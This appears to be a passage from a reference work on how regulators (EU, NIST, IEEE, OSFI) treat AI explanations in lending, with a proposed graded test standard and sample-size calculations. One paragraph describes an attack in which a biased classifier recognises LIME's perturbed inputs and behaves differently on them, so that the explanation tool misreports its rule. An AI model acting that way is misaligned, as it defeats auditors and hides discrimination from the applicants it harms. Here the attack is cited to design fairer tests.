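Rejected applicants may themselves have a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people who consider that a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article sets no test of whether the explanations are true. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who was refused a loan because of a sentence about religion, but received a clear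 explanation about debt, would challenge the wrong reason.

The right may also add little to existing law. It applies only where no other EU law provides it, and a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it is secondary to an equivalent right in the EU's data protection law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The amended Act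 also exempts most systems already in service on the relevant date until somebody significantly changes their design, so a private lender could start using a model in November 2027 and keep it, unchanged, outside these rules.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more explicit that an explanation has to be true. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose these principles for the institute:

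- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its workings.
- **Meaningful:** the intended readers understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough.

Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy, also called faithfulness, from decision accuracy, since a lender can be right to reject an applicant and still give a false reason. They set no threshold for explanation accuracy. In 2021 researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Phillips and colleagues also wanted flexible measures, because a simple explanation may suit a lay reader better than a detailed one that describes the computation more fully.

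The engineering association IEEE (2021) describes its standard 7001 as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, including loan recommendation software. According to *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues, the draft standard defines transparency as passing on information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. The levels differ for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At the lowest level for certifiers, the developer supplies documents that show how it checked the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the checks.

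These levels mainly concern what information people can get. For users, Winfield and colleagues suggest a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?" and, at a higher level, "what would you do if I fell down?" An assessor can easily establish that the robot answers both questions, and can easily verify the second answer by having someone fall down in front of it. To check whether the first answer is honest, as the definition requires, the assessor needs an intervention.

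Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects reviewers who are independent of a model's developers to evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. This expectation is set out in *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions. Institutions set their own explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. OSFI says it added guidance on explainability for every stage of a model's life after institutions asked for more, but the guideline contains no numerical test of an explanation. Two banks could therefore use the same loan model, apply different tests to its explanations and both satisfy OSFI.

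### A graded standard

The table is this reference's own proposal, which no regulator or standards body has adopted. Each row pairs a claim with the evidence a developer should have to present before making it.

| Claim | Test | Comparison | Result that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Outsiders submit their own cases, then reconstruct each decision from the log alone | The outsiders' notes of what they submitted and received | The log omits or misstates promised details more often than the stated limit |
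| The explanation is faithful | Testers change factors that the explanation names and factors that it omits, then rerun the model | Randomly chosen factors, and the best post-hoc explanations | The effects differ from the stated ones by more than the tolerance, or an omitted factor changes too many decisions |
| The explanation predicts outputs | Observers predict the model's outputs for changed inputs | The same observers without explanations, and with another model's explanations | Accuracy rises by less than the stated margin, either overall or on the cases that matter to the audit |
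| People find faults with it | Auditors search faulty and sound models within a time limit, and demonstrate each fault they report | Auditors who have an equally capable opaque model and the best post-hoc tools | Auditors find too few extra faults, or raise more false alarms than the stated limit |

The claims are ordered from the most modest to the one closest to an audit. A developer should make only the claims it has tested, and keep the word "auditable" for a system that has passed the fault-finding test. If the lender's supplier has tested only its log, it can make the true and useful claim that it keeps a complete record of every decision.

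Passing one test doesn't imply passing those above it in the table. An explanation that names the wrong cause can still help observers predict outputs. One that is not very faithful might help auditors find more faults in the system, if it prompts them to try useful changes. The developer could then claim that the system helps people find faults, but not that its explanations are faithful.

When an equation guarantees part of the match, as it does at the last layer of the Guide Labs model, testers can spend most of their time on the parts it doesn't guarantee.

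### Rules for a fair test

Developers should state their thresholds and which result counts before testing. Suppose a developer measures five independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. Even if the explanations do nothing, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. To prevent this, the developer should name one main outcome, the margin it promises and the method of analysis, and deposit all three with a third party.

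The opaque model must be as capable as the readable one, for example with accuracy within one percentage point on the same unseen applications. A less accurate model makes more mistakes, some of which may reveal its faults. Its auditors also need the best post-hoc tools. Such tools differed widely in *Pando*, so a developer could easily win the comparison by choosing weak ones for the opaque model. An independent tester should choose the tools and give both groups of auditors the same training and computing budget.

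The developer shouldn't choose the test inputs or the faults either. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that shows why. LIME, a popular post-hoc explanation tool, runs a model on many slightly altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Slack and colleagues wrapped a biased classifier in a program that recognised such copies. The system gave the biased answers on real inputs but followed a different rule on the altered copies, so LIME described the wrong rule. A dishonest lender could hide a rule about religion in the same way. Testers should therefore use realistic applications that the system can't distinguish from its ordinary work, and confirm that they are testing the version that makes the real decisions.

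A developer should report more than the average residual. If explained variables cover 90 per cent of the prediction on average across 10,000 loan applications, they could cover about 92 per cent for 9,500 ordinary applications and only 50 per cent for the 500 that mention religion. The developer should publish coverage for each group that the lender's policy protects, reporting named and unnamed variables separately. It should also set the residual to zero and report how many decisions change, because even a small residual can change the outcome of a borderline case. No one can calculate a residual for written reasoning. The nearest equivalent is the share of decisions that change when testers alter something the reasoning never mentions.

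Fine-tuning can change what a concept variable responds to while its label stays the same, so a result for last year's model may not hold for this year's. OSFI already lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a new review. Because repeating the whole fault-finding study after every update would be unrealistic, a developer could rerun the automated tests of faithfulness and coverage each time, and repeat the study with auditors when those results move outside a range fixed in advance. Automated tests may not show whether the explanations still help auditors, since Colin and colleagues found that removal scores didn't predict which heat maps helped people. The study therefore also needs an expiry date, after which it is repeated even if the automated results haven't changed.

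Finally, outsiders should run the test. OSFI requires reviewers to be independent of the developers but lets them work for the same institution, which may be enough for a bank checking a model for its own use. A company that sells the model has more to gain from a good result, so its customers need a tester whose contract guarantees payment and the right to publish, whatever the outcome. The tester also needs enough access to repeat the developer's own checks, similar to what the IEEE draft gives certifiers at its higher levels.

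### How many trials a convincing result needs

Suppose the developer expects auditors to find the planted fault in 80 per cent of readable models and 70 per cent of opaque ones. The number of trials each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when none exists to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which is called its power. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two groups' results. The denominator is the square of the difference, so the number of trials needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling 75 from 80 per cent takes about 1,090 trials per group, while telling 60 from 80 per cent takes about 80.

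A trial is one auditor's search of one faulty model, and the formula assumes that trials are independent. If 29 auditors in each group examine ten models apiece, each group has 290 searches, but fewer than 290 independent ones, because a skilled auditor will do well on most of the ten. The usual correction multiplies the required number of searches by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of searches per auditor and r is the correlation between results from the same auditor. If r is only 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 550 searches by 55 auditors. The planted faults must also vary, because if every model contains the same rule about religion, the study measures only how easily people find that rule, even with thousands of searches.

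The result should include a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data. The table shows how a tester would judge a promised advantage of 10 percentage points after 290 independent trials per group.

| Faults found, readable model | Faults found, opaque model | Difference and approximate interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 10 points (3 to 17) | An advantage exists, though perhaps a smaller one than promised |
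| 75% | 70% | 5 points (−2 to 12) | Unresolved |
| 72% | 70% | 2 points (−5 to 9) | The promised advantage is refuted |

A small study rarely refutes a claim. With 20 faulty models per group and success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 48 points. A developer could avoid an unfavourable result by running a study this small, so the agreement made before testing has to fix the number of trials as well as the margin.

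Testing the record takes much less work, and a few days may be enough. Suppose the supplier claims that its log omits promised details in fewer than 1 per cent of decisions. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a tester who reconstructed 300 randomly chosen decisions would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no omissions. Finding none would therefore be reasonable support for the claim.

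### Too expensive, and unfair to readable systems?

Fault-finding studies are expensive. With 290 trials in each of two groups and two hours per search, auditors would work for 1,160 hours, before allowing for repeated searches by the same people or for the fault-free models needed to count false alarms. A large bank could afford this for a model that decides hundreds of thousands of applications, but a start-up with a promising architecture probably couldn't.

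AI investigators could do thousands of searches for much less money, and would help show which faults are worth including. But their results would support only a claim about AI investigators, since Hong and Roth found that a language model's predictions often differ from people's. A start-up would do better to claim less. It could test its log and the faithfulness of its explanations, publish both results, and wait to call its architecture "auditable" until a customer or a public body pays for the larger study.

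The fault-finding test asks only whether the readable design helps more than an opaque one, so a design can pass without giving perfect explanations. This answers people who would object that nobody asks this much of a human loan officer. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that such explanations are largely unreliable, which is a good reason not to demand perfect ones from a machine.

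The worry about favouring opaque systems is more serious. A developer who makes a claim risks a published failure, which a rival can avoid by claiming nothing. NIST's principles have the same gap, because they apply only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Article 13 of the AI Act does cover opaque models, since it applies to high-risk systems of every design, and in the Canadian guideline OSFI expects institutions to consider alternative controls for black boxes. But neither would produce a score for an opaque model that could be compared with its rival's.

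Publishing the full result would reduce the unfairness. Suppose the developer promised that auditors would find 10 percentage points more of the faults with the readable model than with the opaque one, and they found 75 per cent with the readable model and 70 per cent with the opaque one. A lender who read only that the readable model "missed its target" might switch to a competitor whose opaque model nobody has tested. With both percentages, the lender could see that there is no reason to think auditors would do better there.

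The lender could also require every supplier to enter its model in the fault-finding test, since auditors can search even a model that doesn't explain itself. The supplier of an opaque model would provide the best post-hoc tools it could find, and the lender would compare the results. Suppliers would then gain nothing by declining to claim auditability. A large bank can insist on this by making testing a condition of the contract, but a small credit union may have to accept whatever evidence the supplier offers, unless a regulator requires the test from everyone.
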